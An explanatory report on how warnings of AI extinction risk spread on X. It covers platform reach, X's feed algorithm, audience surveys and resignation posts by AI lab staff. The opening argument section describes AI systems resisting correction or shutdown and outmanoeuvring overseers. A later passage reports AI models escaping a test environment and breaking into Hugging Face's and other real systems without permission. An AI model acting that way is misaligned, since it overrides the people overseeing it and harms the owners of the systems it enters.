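# Social media and opinion on AI extinction risk: who is reached and what changes

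## What is the argument about AI extinction, and how could social media spread it?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all or nearly all humans. The broader term "existential risk" also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The AI safety movement consists of researchers, nonprofits, donors and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They argue their case partly on social media, above all on X (called Twitter until July 2023). Opponents who respond there include the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, who want faster AI development and oppose most limits on it. Both camps try to reach the general public and a much smaller group of journalists, legislators, regulators and researchers whose work shapes policy.

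### The argument and the main objection

The argument is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. Specifying exactly what people want from such a system is hard, so it may pursue a goal that its makers never intended. Whatever that goal is, the system will reach it more easily if it keeps running, keeps the goal unchanged and gathers resources, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it or switch it off. If it is also a far better strategist than those people, they will fail and probably won't get a second attempt. Humanity then survives only if the system's goals happen to allow it.

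Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, include one more step when they reconstruct this reasoning, which is that a system able to improve its own intelligence might go from human level to far beyond it in a short time. They also describe a separate path to extinction, in which people use AI to make something like an engineered pathogen, but loss of control is the more prominent worry in the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, lists three conditions that must all hold for loss of control to happen: AI systems need the capability to undermine human control, they need a propensity to use it, and people have to deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. A sceptic who denies any one of these can reject the conclusion.

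Most sceptics deny that AI will be capable of causing extinction, or expect people to notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimists' leading argument was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because engineers design it, whereas animals evolved. The interviews go back to 2018, so some of these forecasts predate the systems they concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar split among 111 AI experts, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

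Koçak and colleagues also examined what kind of disagreement this is. They compared 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments to find root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. On average, about 40% of these concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values. The speakers were guests on one podcast, not the whole field, and a language model classified the disagreements. But if the result is even roughly right, it matters for campaigning, because new evidence or a better argument can change people's forecasts but seldom changes their values. Koçak and colleagues warn that the dispute could still become one about identity.

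One popular objection grants that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but holds that people would have many chances to stop it, either by not building it or by shutting it down. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people could decide not to build it but doubt that they could shut it down later, since a superintelligence could presumably persuade or outmanoeuvre them. Another popular objection is that talk of extinction draws effort away from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of that, and note that legislators have kept passing laws on present harms. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk is not neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Still, anyone can check this second objection, because it implies that attention to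 one risk reduces attention to another.

### How a post travels on X

On X, users follow other accounts and see their posts in a feed. A user can repost a post, which shows it to their own followers, or quote it, which does the same with a comment added. Reposts and quotes alone can therefore bring a post to people who don't follow its author. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), using data from before Twitter became X, counted about 7,400 accounts that users followed in their chronological feeds and about 4,800 that they didn't follow, which appeared because of retweets. In the feed that Twitter ranked by expected engagement, accounts that users didn't follow outnumbered those they did, by about 3,900 to 3,400.

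Most people see the ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited active US users in summer 2023. At recruitment, 76% of them were using the algorithmic "For you" feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

X released code for this feed on 20 January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported, and updated it in May. In the accompanying description, X (2026) explains the process in stages. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. It adds posts from everyone else, which it finds by matching a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour against numerical summaries of posts. It throws out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model derived from Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely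 the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post: like it, reply, repost, quote, linger on it, follow the author, mute the author, report it and so on. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts after some adjustments, including one that stops a single author from filling it.

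Agreement is not among the fifteen actions. The model learns from what users did, so quoting an extinction warning to ridicule it still counts as quoting it. The description gives the formula but not the sizes of the weights, so we can't work out how much a hostile quotation helps a post. Wiedemann points out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than it looks, since a trained model now controls the selection, whereas earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts.

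Ranking also seems to concentrate attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a purely chronological feed would lower engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, though engagement rose in about a third of the months. Users would spread their retweets more evenly over the accounts they already follow, whereas the algorithm favours accounts that similar users like. If that holds for posts about AI, a few warnings will spread very widely while most reach almost no one.

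### Views, engagement and reach

The number under a post on X is its view count. A view is one display of the post on a screen, and it is easy to mistake for a person. According to X's *About view counts*, somebody who sees a post on the web and then again on a phone counts as two views, and authors add to the total by looking at their own posts. X's documentation for developers likewise describes these displays as ["not unique"](#)

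X counts reposts and quote posts separately, so a repost total leaves out everyone who shared the post with a comment. The view count also excludes people who see the post embedded in a news article.

Reach is the number of different people who saw the message, and X does not show it. A hundred million views could come from a hundred million people who each saw a post once, or from ten million who each saw it ten times. Commercial monitoring tools offer an "estimated reach", but according to the definition quoted in *X Insights metrics* (2026), a question on the user forum of the monitoring firm Meltwater, this is an estimate of the potential audience based on follower counts. Views are easily mistaken for reach. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee's resignation post passed 100 million views in September 2026, but a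 few paragraphs later gives the figure as "over 100 million accounts".

Engagement means the likes, replies, reposts and quotations a post receives. Unlike a view, it shows that somebody reacted, but the reply count includes angry and admiring replies alike.

### Two routes to influence

A post can change opinion directly, when someone reads the argument and finds it convincing. The size of this effect depends on how many people the post reaches and what share of them it persuades.

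A post can also influence people who never see it, when a reporter who reads it writes an article, a legislator's aide puts its argument in a briefing, or a researcher repeats it to colleagues. In these cases, who reads the post matters much more than how many people do. A post with two thousand views might have more effect than one with two million if one of its two thousand readers drafts bills.

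Communication researchers call this second pattern the two-step flow. Elihu Katz's 1957 review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, examined the hypothesis that ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to less active people. It concluded that successive studies had largely supported the hypothesis. Social media might have made these intermediaries unnecessary. In the "one-step flow" that Bennett and Manheim proposed in 2006, the platform itself delivers to each user the information that suits them. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026) compared the two ideas in a study of Italian Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic. It found both direct paths from news sources to the public and paths that ran through political leaders.

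Serafino, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, reconstructed the most likely paths by which links to news outlets spread among 1.7 million Twitter accounts during the 2020 US election. Only 5% of the accounts got the news directly from an outlet, while 55% got it through one intermediary and most of the rest through two. Politicians and journalists accounted for 41% of the intermediaries' connections, other influencers for 27.5% and ordinary users for 31%. Because the method misses people who read a story without retweeting it, it probably understates how many get news directly from outlets. The study also did not measure whether beliefs spread along with the links.

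The chain Katz described began with the mass media, but a warning about AI extinction can start with one employee's post on X and reach a newspaper afterwards.

### Attention, acceptability and cascades

Agenda setting is influence over which issues people pay attention to, rather than what they think about them. For example, a week of front pages about AI disasters may get voters talking about AI without moving them for or against a new law. Salience is how important an issue is to someone compared with other issues. AI extinction has low salience for a voter who agrees that AI could kill everyone but chooses a candidate based on rent and healthcare.

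Gauthier and colleagues tested how X's feed algorithm affects political opinions, though not opinions about AI. They randomly assigned users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also shifted their views of the war in Ukraine and of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, so the effect went beyond agenda setting, but their party loyalty did not measurably change. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently in part because people kept following the activist accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to.

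The Overton window is the range of positions that a politician can safely hold at a given time. Joseph Overton, an analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. Lichtenberg applies it to the claim that AI could cause human extinction, which researchers discussed for years but which rarely came up on the floor of the US Senate. The window can move without many people changing their private opinions if those who already held a view become willing to voice it.

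An availability cascade is a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it, which leads more people to repeat it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) introduced the term, drawing on the psychological finding that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Some people join a cascade because they lack information and reasonably take their cue from what others seem to believe. Others have their own view but go along in public to win approval or avoid censure. On X, for instance, an engineer with no settled view might see a dozen respected colleagues share a warning about AI extinction and conclude that it has some merit. If a colleague who doubts the warning says nothing, the next reader might think the field is unanimous. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start this process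 "availability entrepreneurs".

A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein's main cases are scares they consider overblown, such as the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. But their list of cascades also includes the struggle for black civil rights, and they say such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on neglected problems. A cascade can presumably amplify dismissal too, if mocking the warning becomes fashionable. The popularity of a post about extinction is therefore very weak evidence for or against the risk.

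### Three questions to ask of any post

Anyone who says a post influenced its audience is making three separate claims: that the audience saw the post, that they paid attention to it, and that it changed a belief or a decision.

View counts can show that people saw something, but not that a particular group did. That requires a record of what appeared on identifiable people's screens, or at least credible testimony from them. Gauthier and colleagues got such a record by paying some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feeds.

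Attention has its own signs, which among the public are replies, reposts, searches and answers to survey questions about which issues matter. A journalist might write an article that cites the post, and a legislator might ask a question in a hearing. Timing alone is poor evidence that a post drew a journalist's attention, since the post and the article may both be reactions to the same event.

To show that a message changed people's beliefs, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, ideally after assigning them to the two groups at random. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) is a good model. Its researchers assigned consenting users either to an unaltered feed or to one of five re-ranked feeds, then separately measured what the users saw, what they did on the platform and what political attitudes they reported in repeated surveys. Effects on decisions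 are harder to show, because researchers cannot run this kind of experiment on a senator's vote. The best available evidence is usually a document or first-hand account that links the decision to the message, along with some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

Changing what people see on social media does not necessarily change their opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that the political content these users saw changed substantially and that they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

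## Who uses X, and who is likely to see these arguments?

*Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 18% of U.S. adults use X, down from 22% in 2023 and 21% in 2025. A post on X can directly reach only these users. The 2026 figure comes from a survey of 5,511 adults between January and June, with an overall margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the fall since 2025 is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

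The United States has about 270 million adults, so 18% is roughly 49 million people. That overstates X's regular audience, because Pew counted anyone who "ever" uses the site, including people who open it twice a year.

The resignation post that passed 100 million views in September 2026 had about two views for every American adult who uses X at all. At least half of those views must have been repeats or displays to people outside that group, such as people abroad.

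### X compared with other platforms

Four other platforms reach far more Americans than X does, and more Americans regularly get news on each of them. The news figures below come from a Pew survey in August 2025, published in *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2025), which the trade site HispanicAd reprinted.

| Platform | US adults who ever use it, 2026 | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 65 and over | US adults who regularly get news there, August 2025 |
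|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | 95% | 65% | 35% |
| Facebook | 70% | 69% | 59% | 38% |
| Instagram | 51% | 79% | 21% | 20% |
| TikTok | 37% | 65% | 11% | 20% |
| X | 18% | 31% | 7% | 12% |

X is most popular among people under 30, but TikTok reaches twice as many of them. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that the share of adults who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 3% in 2020 to 20% in August 2026. Among adults under 30, the share was 39%. A campaigner who only wanted to reach as many Americans as possible would prioritize YouTube videos over posts on X.

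Social media as a whole is becoming more important to Americans as a source of news. *More than half of US adults use social media* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 58% called social media an important way to get news, up from 43% in 2022. The share who called it their most important source rose from 5% to 13%. But the number of people who get news there may not have grown, since *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2025) reports that 53% did so at least sometimes in both 2020 and 2025. The questions are different, but together they suggest that a similar number of people now rely on social media more. Since fewer people use X than in 2022, most of that extra reliance is probably on other platforms.

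According to the trade publication Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 17% of people across 47 markets use X for any purpose, compared with 69% for YouTube, 53% for Instagram and 37% for TikTok. X's share fell by seven percentage points in five years, the largest fall of any platform, although the share who use it for news held steady at 11%. These figures pool many countries, so X could be considerably more or less popular in Britain or in any one EU country.

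### Who the users are

About 23% of men and 14% of women use X, and the gap is proportionally wider for news. In August 2025, 17% of men and 8% of women regularly got news there, according to Pew Research Center. Use differs even more by age. Only 7% of Americans over 65 use X, so a warning posted there will miss nearly all of an age group that votes heavily.

X users also tend to have more education and money than the average American. Pew Research Center found that 22% of college graduates use X, compared with 14% of people who did not go beyond high school. It is used by 24% of people in households with incomes of at least $100,000 and 14% of those in households below $30,000. TikTok is more popular among people with less education, reaching 43% of the least educated group and 28% of graduates. This makes X somewhat better suited to reaching professionals, but far more graduates use YouTube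 (90%) and Facebook (70%).

The party balance has changed a good deal. In 2023 more than a quarter of Democrats used the platform, compared with a fifth of Republicans, as Techyes' *Pew social media landscape 2025* recounts. By 2026 the shares were 19% and 20%. Comparing those two years, then, X became balanced because Democratic use fell, while Republican use ended up about where it had started. (Both parties' figures include people who lean towards the party.)

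The partisan balance may have shifted further among people who get news on X. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Get News on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* notes that this group leaned heavily Democratic before 2023, when it became more evenly divided. In August 2025, 14% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats regularly got news there. The difference is modest, so X is still one of the places where a warning about AI can reach supporters of both parties.

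Bluesky, a rival that attracted some of the users who left X, is much less politically balanced. According to Techyes, 8% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans used it in 2025. An AI safety campaigner trying to reach Democrats would find fewer than half as many there as on X, and almost no Republicans.

### What people use X for

In Pew's 2025 data, 57% of X users regularly got news there, the highest share for any site, according to MediaPost's *Good News/Bad News On Where Americans Are Getting Their News*. A year earlier, about half did. Either the people who left X mostly used it for other things, or those who stayed came to rely on it more for news. The steady international figure for news use fits both explanations.

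In Pew's 2024 survey of X users, 65% said news was at least a minor reason they used the site, and a quarter said it was a major reason. On the site, 85% saw people expressing opinions about current events, and 79% saw jokes about them. Users will often encounter a warning about extinction through someone's opinion of it or a joke about it.

Among people who regularly got news on X, eight in ten got some of it from news outlets or journalists, three-quarters from strangers outside Pew's other categories, and 49% from influencers or celebrities. Advocacy groups and nonprofits supplied news to 46%, so AI safety organisations could reach users in a way many already get news, although Pew's question covered advocacy of every kind. Friends and family were the least common source, at 26%, so a warning can reach many people on X without coming from someone they know.

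About 31% of these readers told Pew Research Center that they would have got most of the news they saw on X elsewhere. Another 29% said they would have missed most of it without X, and the rest described an even mix. In addition, 37% said they extremely or fairly often saw news there that seemed inaccurate. So X users who have heard of AI extinction risk may not have heard of it on X, and those who saw the claim there did not necessarily trust it.

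### Journalists

Campaigners have had good reason to accept this small audience because it included so many reporters. In 2022 Pew Research Center found that 94% of US journalists used social media for work. Twitter was the most or second most used site for 69% of them, compared with 52% for Facebook, according to *Twitter is the go-to social media site for U.S. journalists*, a Pew article that HispanicAd reprinted. Among journalists under 30, Twitter's share was 83%. Only 13% of the public regularly got news on Twitter at the time.

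Journalists have become less attached to X since then. Borges, in *Examining Muck Rack's "State of Journalism in 2026" Report*, summarises a survey by Muck Rack, which sells public relations software. In 2026, 17% of journalists named X as their most valuable platform, down from 36% in 2024, putting it behind Facebook at 28% and LinkedIn at 20%. Borges gives the sample as more than 1,000 journalists, while MediaPost gives it as 897, most of them in the US. With either sample size, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

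Muck Rack's competitor Cision asked about use rather than value, surveying more than 1,800 journalists around the world for its *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026). PR Newswire's *Quick Takeaways from the 2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) says that 37% regularly used X for work. LinkedIn led with 62%, and RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* adds that Instagram had 54% and Facebook 53%. PR Newswire, which belongs to Cision, describes X as "out". That seems too strong, because the share of journalists who regularly use X for work is still about twice the share of people in the Reuters Institute's 47 markets who use it for any reason.

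Cision's 37% and Pew's 69% are not directly comparable. Pew asked American journalists to pick out the sites they used most, while Cision asked an international group of journalists which ones they used regularly, so the figures could differ even if nobody had left Twitter. Cision and Muck Rack both serve the public relations industry, and the journalists who answer their surveys may not be typical.

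Mumbrella's *Journalists abandoning X, anxious about AI* gives the results of an Australian survey of 521 journalists, conducted by the media monitoring company Medianet for its 2025 report. In the previous year, 15% had quit X or deleted their accounts, and 40% had cut back. The survey found that 48% still used it. A reporter who has cut back still counts as a user but has fewer chances to see any particular post.

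Many journalists also use social media to publish rather than to read. In the Muck Rack survey, 45% said social media was very important for promoting their work, but only 21% said it was very important for producing that work, down from 33% in 2024. These figures combine all platforms and all kinds of journalist. Reporters who cover AI might well depend on X more than sports or local reporters do, because AI companies and their employees announce so much there. Unfortunately, the surveys don't give separate results for AI reporters, the group the AI safety movement most wants to reach.

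### Influencers, legislators and researchers

In Pew's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025), 21% of US adults regularly got news from news influencers, people with large social media followings who post about current events. The share was the same in 2024. That audience is larger than the whole adult US audience of X. An influencer who repeats a warning from X in a YouTube video could therefore show it to more people than the original post did, and most of them would never have opened X.

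Legislators' official accounts are public and easy to count, but aides commonly write the posts, so an active account is weak evidence that the legislator reads anything on X. The aide may be the one who sees the replies. Counting the accounts that have gone quiet since 2022 would measure a change in posting, but people in a legislator's office can keep reading X after the office stops posting.

The share of AI researchers who use X depends on whether the group means everyone who publishes at the main machine learning conferences, the technical staff of a few leading companies, or the much smaller number who work on safety. Some researchers post under pseudonyms, and others read every day without posting. The easiest to find are those who post often under their own names, and they may have stronger or more settled views about extinction than colleagues who don't post. Their accounts are therefore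 a poor basis for estimating how many researchers use X or what the field thinks.

### Who sees posts about AI extinction

All these figures describe who could see a warning, and the view count doesn't identify who did. The author's follower list is a poor guide to who saw it. Many followers miss any given post because they are offline or the algorithm shows them other posts. Many of the people who do see it aren't followers, since the ranked feed includes many posts from accounts users don't follow. Follower lists also include critics, abandoned accounts and automated ones, and it is seldom possible to tell from a username whether someone drafts legislation.

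The people who repost or reply are easier to identify, but they are unusual too. A legislative aide who agrees with a warning may have professional reasons not to react to it in public. Data on reposts and replies would leave out that aide but include people who enjoy arguing about AI.

A better method would be to sample an audience, such as congressional staff, and record what appears in their feeds, with their consent, using a browser extension like the one Gauthier and colleagues used. Researchers could then count the posts about extinction and compare the result with a sample of the general public. The extension would miss what people see in the phone app, and staff who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Researchers would still learn more from a few hundred participants than from a list of a million followers.

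For now, the best guide to who sees warnings about AI on X is how the feed works. It matches posts to users' past behaviour, so it presumably shows most of these warnings to people who already read about AI. That group would include many of the researchers, technology reporters and policy staff whom campaigners want to reach, but relatively few voters who have never thought about the subject. The total audience could be small. If, to take an illustrative figure, one in ten of the Americans who regularly get news on X saw a particular warning, that would be about 3 million people, or 1.2% of US adults.

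| Audience | How many are on X | How they use it | How good the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 18% ever use it (2026), about 49 million people | 12% regularly get news there (August 2025) | Good: large representative surveys, though people report their own habits |
| Adults in 47 markets | 17% use it for any purpose (2026) | 11% use it for news | Fair: the pooled figures hide differences between countries |
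| Journalists | 37% regularly use it for work (2026, international); 48% in Australia (2025) | 17% call it their most valuable platform; many use social media mainly to promote their work | Fair: industry surveys, with questions that differ from Pew's in 2022 |
| News influencers | Not covered by these surveys | 49% of Americans who get news on X get some from influencers or celebrities (2024) | Good on their audience, poor on what they read |
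| Legislators and staff | Official accounts are public and countable | Aides often write the posts; reading leaves no public trace | Poor on who reads |
| AI researchers | Depends on who counts as one | The frequent posters are visible, the silent readers are not | Poor |
| People who see posts about AI extinction | View counts give displays, not people | Probably people who already follow AI, judging by how the feed selects posts | Very poor: follower lists and replies are weak substitutes |

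## How have warnings of AI extinction spread on X since 2023?

Researchers and AI company employees have repeatedly posted much the same warning on X since 2023, but the posts' reach has varied widely. Two resignation posts, in May 2024 and February 2026, drew about 6 million and 1 million views. A third, in September 2026, passed 150 million views in two days, and senators were quoting it that same week.

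### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, signed it. The main news outlets began covering the letter on 28 March.

In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) studied how the letter affected conversation on Twitter. They collected tweets from 15 March to 12 April that mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI together with a term like "generative" or "large language model", and recorded who replied to, retweeted or mentioned whom. They counted the tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm", which they took to be the letter's most salient words. The count jumped on 28 March and returned to its usual level the next day. Retweets of a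 few influential accounts accounted for much of the jump.

The letter had even less effect on the tone of the conversation. Two programs scored each tweet from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the daily average stayed slightly above zero (0.020 to 0.181 on one program, 0.046 to 0.154 on the other). Jess and Bayhan conclude that the letter had very little influence on sentiment. This is weak evidence about belief, because a tweet calling AI a terrible danger would get a similar score to one calling the letter a terrible mistake. The scores are also noisy, and one tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT got 0.047 from one program and -0.681 from the other. The study also left out quote tweets, where people often mock or dispute what they are sharing, and its search terms selected people who already talked about language models.

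The study also traced the influence of Musk and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It followed every chain of later interactions starting from each man and found that Musk could have reached 799 of the network's 1,323 accounts, and Altman 708. But Musk never tweeted directly about the letter, and most of the network was already connected to Altman by 25 March, before the letter made the news. Those chains show people talking about OpenAI in general. Adding up the connections of a letter's famous signers will therefore overestimate how many people heard about the letter from them.

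A second public statement followed on 30 May 2023, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signers agreed, in 22 words, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those companies' leaders could sign because the statement contained no specific demand, while signers of the pause letter had demanded something the companies didn't want to do. People could share the full text in a single tweet, and politicians in several countries soon referred to it.

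The most famous individual warning of spring 2023 started in *The New York Times*, not on Twitter. Hinton told the newspaper that he had left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%.

### The accelerationists' answer

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began on Twitter in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement whose donors pay for much of the research on AI safety. The best-known e/acc account, Beff Jezos, was anonymous until December 2023, when *Forbes* identified its owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting a computer chip company. Supporters added "e/acc" to their display names and called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

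They argue that technological growth is the main source of human welfare, so every year of delay leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. They also hold that competition between many developers is safer than control by a few, and that strict rules would leave control of the technology to governments and the largest companies. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made a similar case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

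The label let readers tell from a display name which side someone was on before reading the argument. That made the dispute look more like one between teams, which Koçak and colleagues warned about. The label probably also helped spread the warnings, since quoting a post to mock it still shows it to the quoter's followers. Many people who followed e/acc accounts must have first seen the extinction argument quoted alongside an insult.

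### Insiders resign

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote on X that safety culture at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, left the same month. The board had fired and then rehired Altman six months earlier, and much of the public saw the departures as part of the same corporate drama.

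Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a post warning that "the world is in peril". The post had roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts after 48 hours.

Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, gives more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic.

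By August 2026, campaigners could cite something that had happened, whereas earlier warnings had mostly described things that might happen one day. OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each announced, about a week apart, that their models had got into real computer systems without permission (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

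### Jacob Coxon's thread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text.

In seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He added that the people building them sincerely believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

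He then discussed why such people keep building it. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He said no private company should be making this gamble. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more viable. But he thought preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI models. His last post asked researchers at the companies whether they should stay quiet or call for different conditions.

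Most of this is Coxon's account of what other people think. He published no documents and described no experiment, so readers who didn't know him had little reason to believe the central claim unless those people confirmed it.

Anthropic researchers responded to Coxon within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees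 were more worried, according to Nolan. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger's reply lost some of its detail as it spread. He had stressed that he considered the risk from current models low, as City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* notes, and that his concern was superintelligence arising from AI systems that build better successors. His time frame was also longer than Coxon's. Coxon's "the end of the decade" means 2030, while Hubinger's decade, counted from September 2026, ends in 2036. The summary of the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) merged the two time frames, saying that Hubinger put extinction at over 10% "this decade". Hubinger had confirmed that people at Anthropic take extinction seriously, but he gave no number for 2030.

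About two-thirds of the views the post had by Sunday came within roughly a day of posting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the count at over 115 million on Wednesday 9 September. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put it at over 150 million by Thursday afternoon, and paddo gave 169 million on Sunday. By the weekend, growth had slowed to about 6 million views a day.

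Coxon started giving interviews the day he posted, and the story reached people who don't normally read about AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, describes an arts reporter asking about "the impending AI apocalypse" in a group chat of journalists, none of whom write about technology. She had never seen that happen before. The story also has an entry in the public monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has an AI-written summary.

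Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo quotes him, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. His agreement is less surprising given that he had signed the July letter, but it meant that nobody in charge at Anthropic was disputing Coxon's description of the danger. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article for communications professionals, argues that the colleagues who agreed with Coxon were a bigger problem for the company than his departure.

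### What the critics said

Critics mainly complained that Coxon had been vague. According to Forlini, the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that such generalities would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't really a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini largely agreed. She wanted screenshots, emails or a named project that a regulator could shut down, though she also thought that a post without details might make it easier for other employees to speak.

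Coxon's interview with Axios supports Krietzberg. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. That doesn't quite contradict his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, because he considers taking part in the race irresponsible in itself. Still, many readers of the first post must have assumed he had witnessed something specific. Forlini's complaint that he suggested no new legislation is less fair, since a temporary ban on improving models would presumably need a law.

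Some people also questioned his motives. He left Anthropic with no shares, because he had been there only four months and employees must stay six to own any. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but that seems an unlikely motive for a thread that also attacked OpenAI.

Some people suspected a stunt to promote Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion. Warning of extinction can also advertise how powerful a product is. But if this was a stunt, Coxon gave up his own shares two months early to raise the value of everyone else's.

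### How many people is 150 million views?

The number of people who saw the post equals those views divided by the average number of views per person. Nobody outside X knows that average, but it was certainly above one, because people returned to read new replies or saw the post again when someone else reposted it.

It is also unclear whether the 150 million views are for one post or for all seven in Coxon's thread, because news reports alternate between "post" and "posts". X counts the views of each post separately, so if the total covers all seven, anyone who read the whole thread was counted at least seven times.

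The table assumes that half of the people were in the United States, which is a guess.

| Average views per person | People worldwide | People in the US | Equivalent share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 million | 50 million | 19% |
| 3 | 50 million | 25 million | 9% |
| 5 | 30 million | 15 million | 6% |
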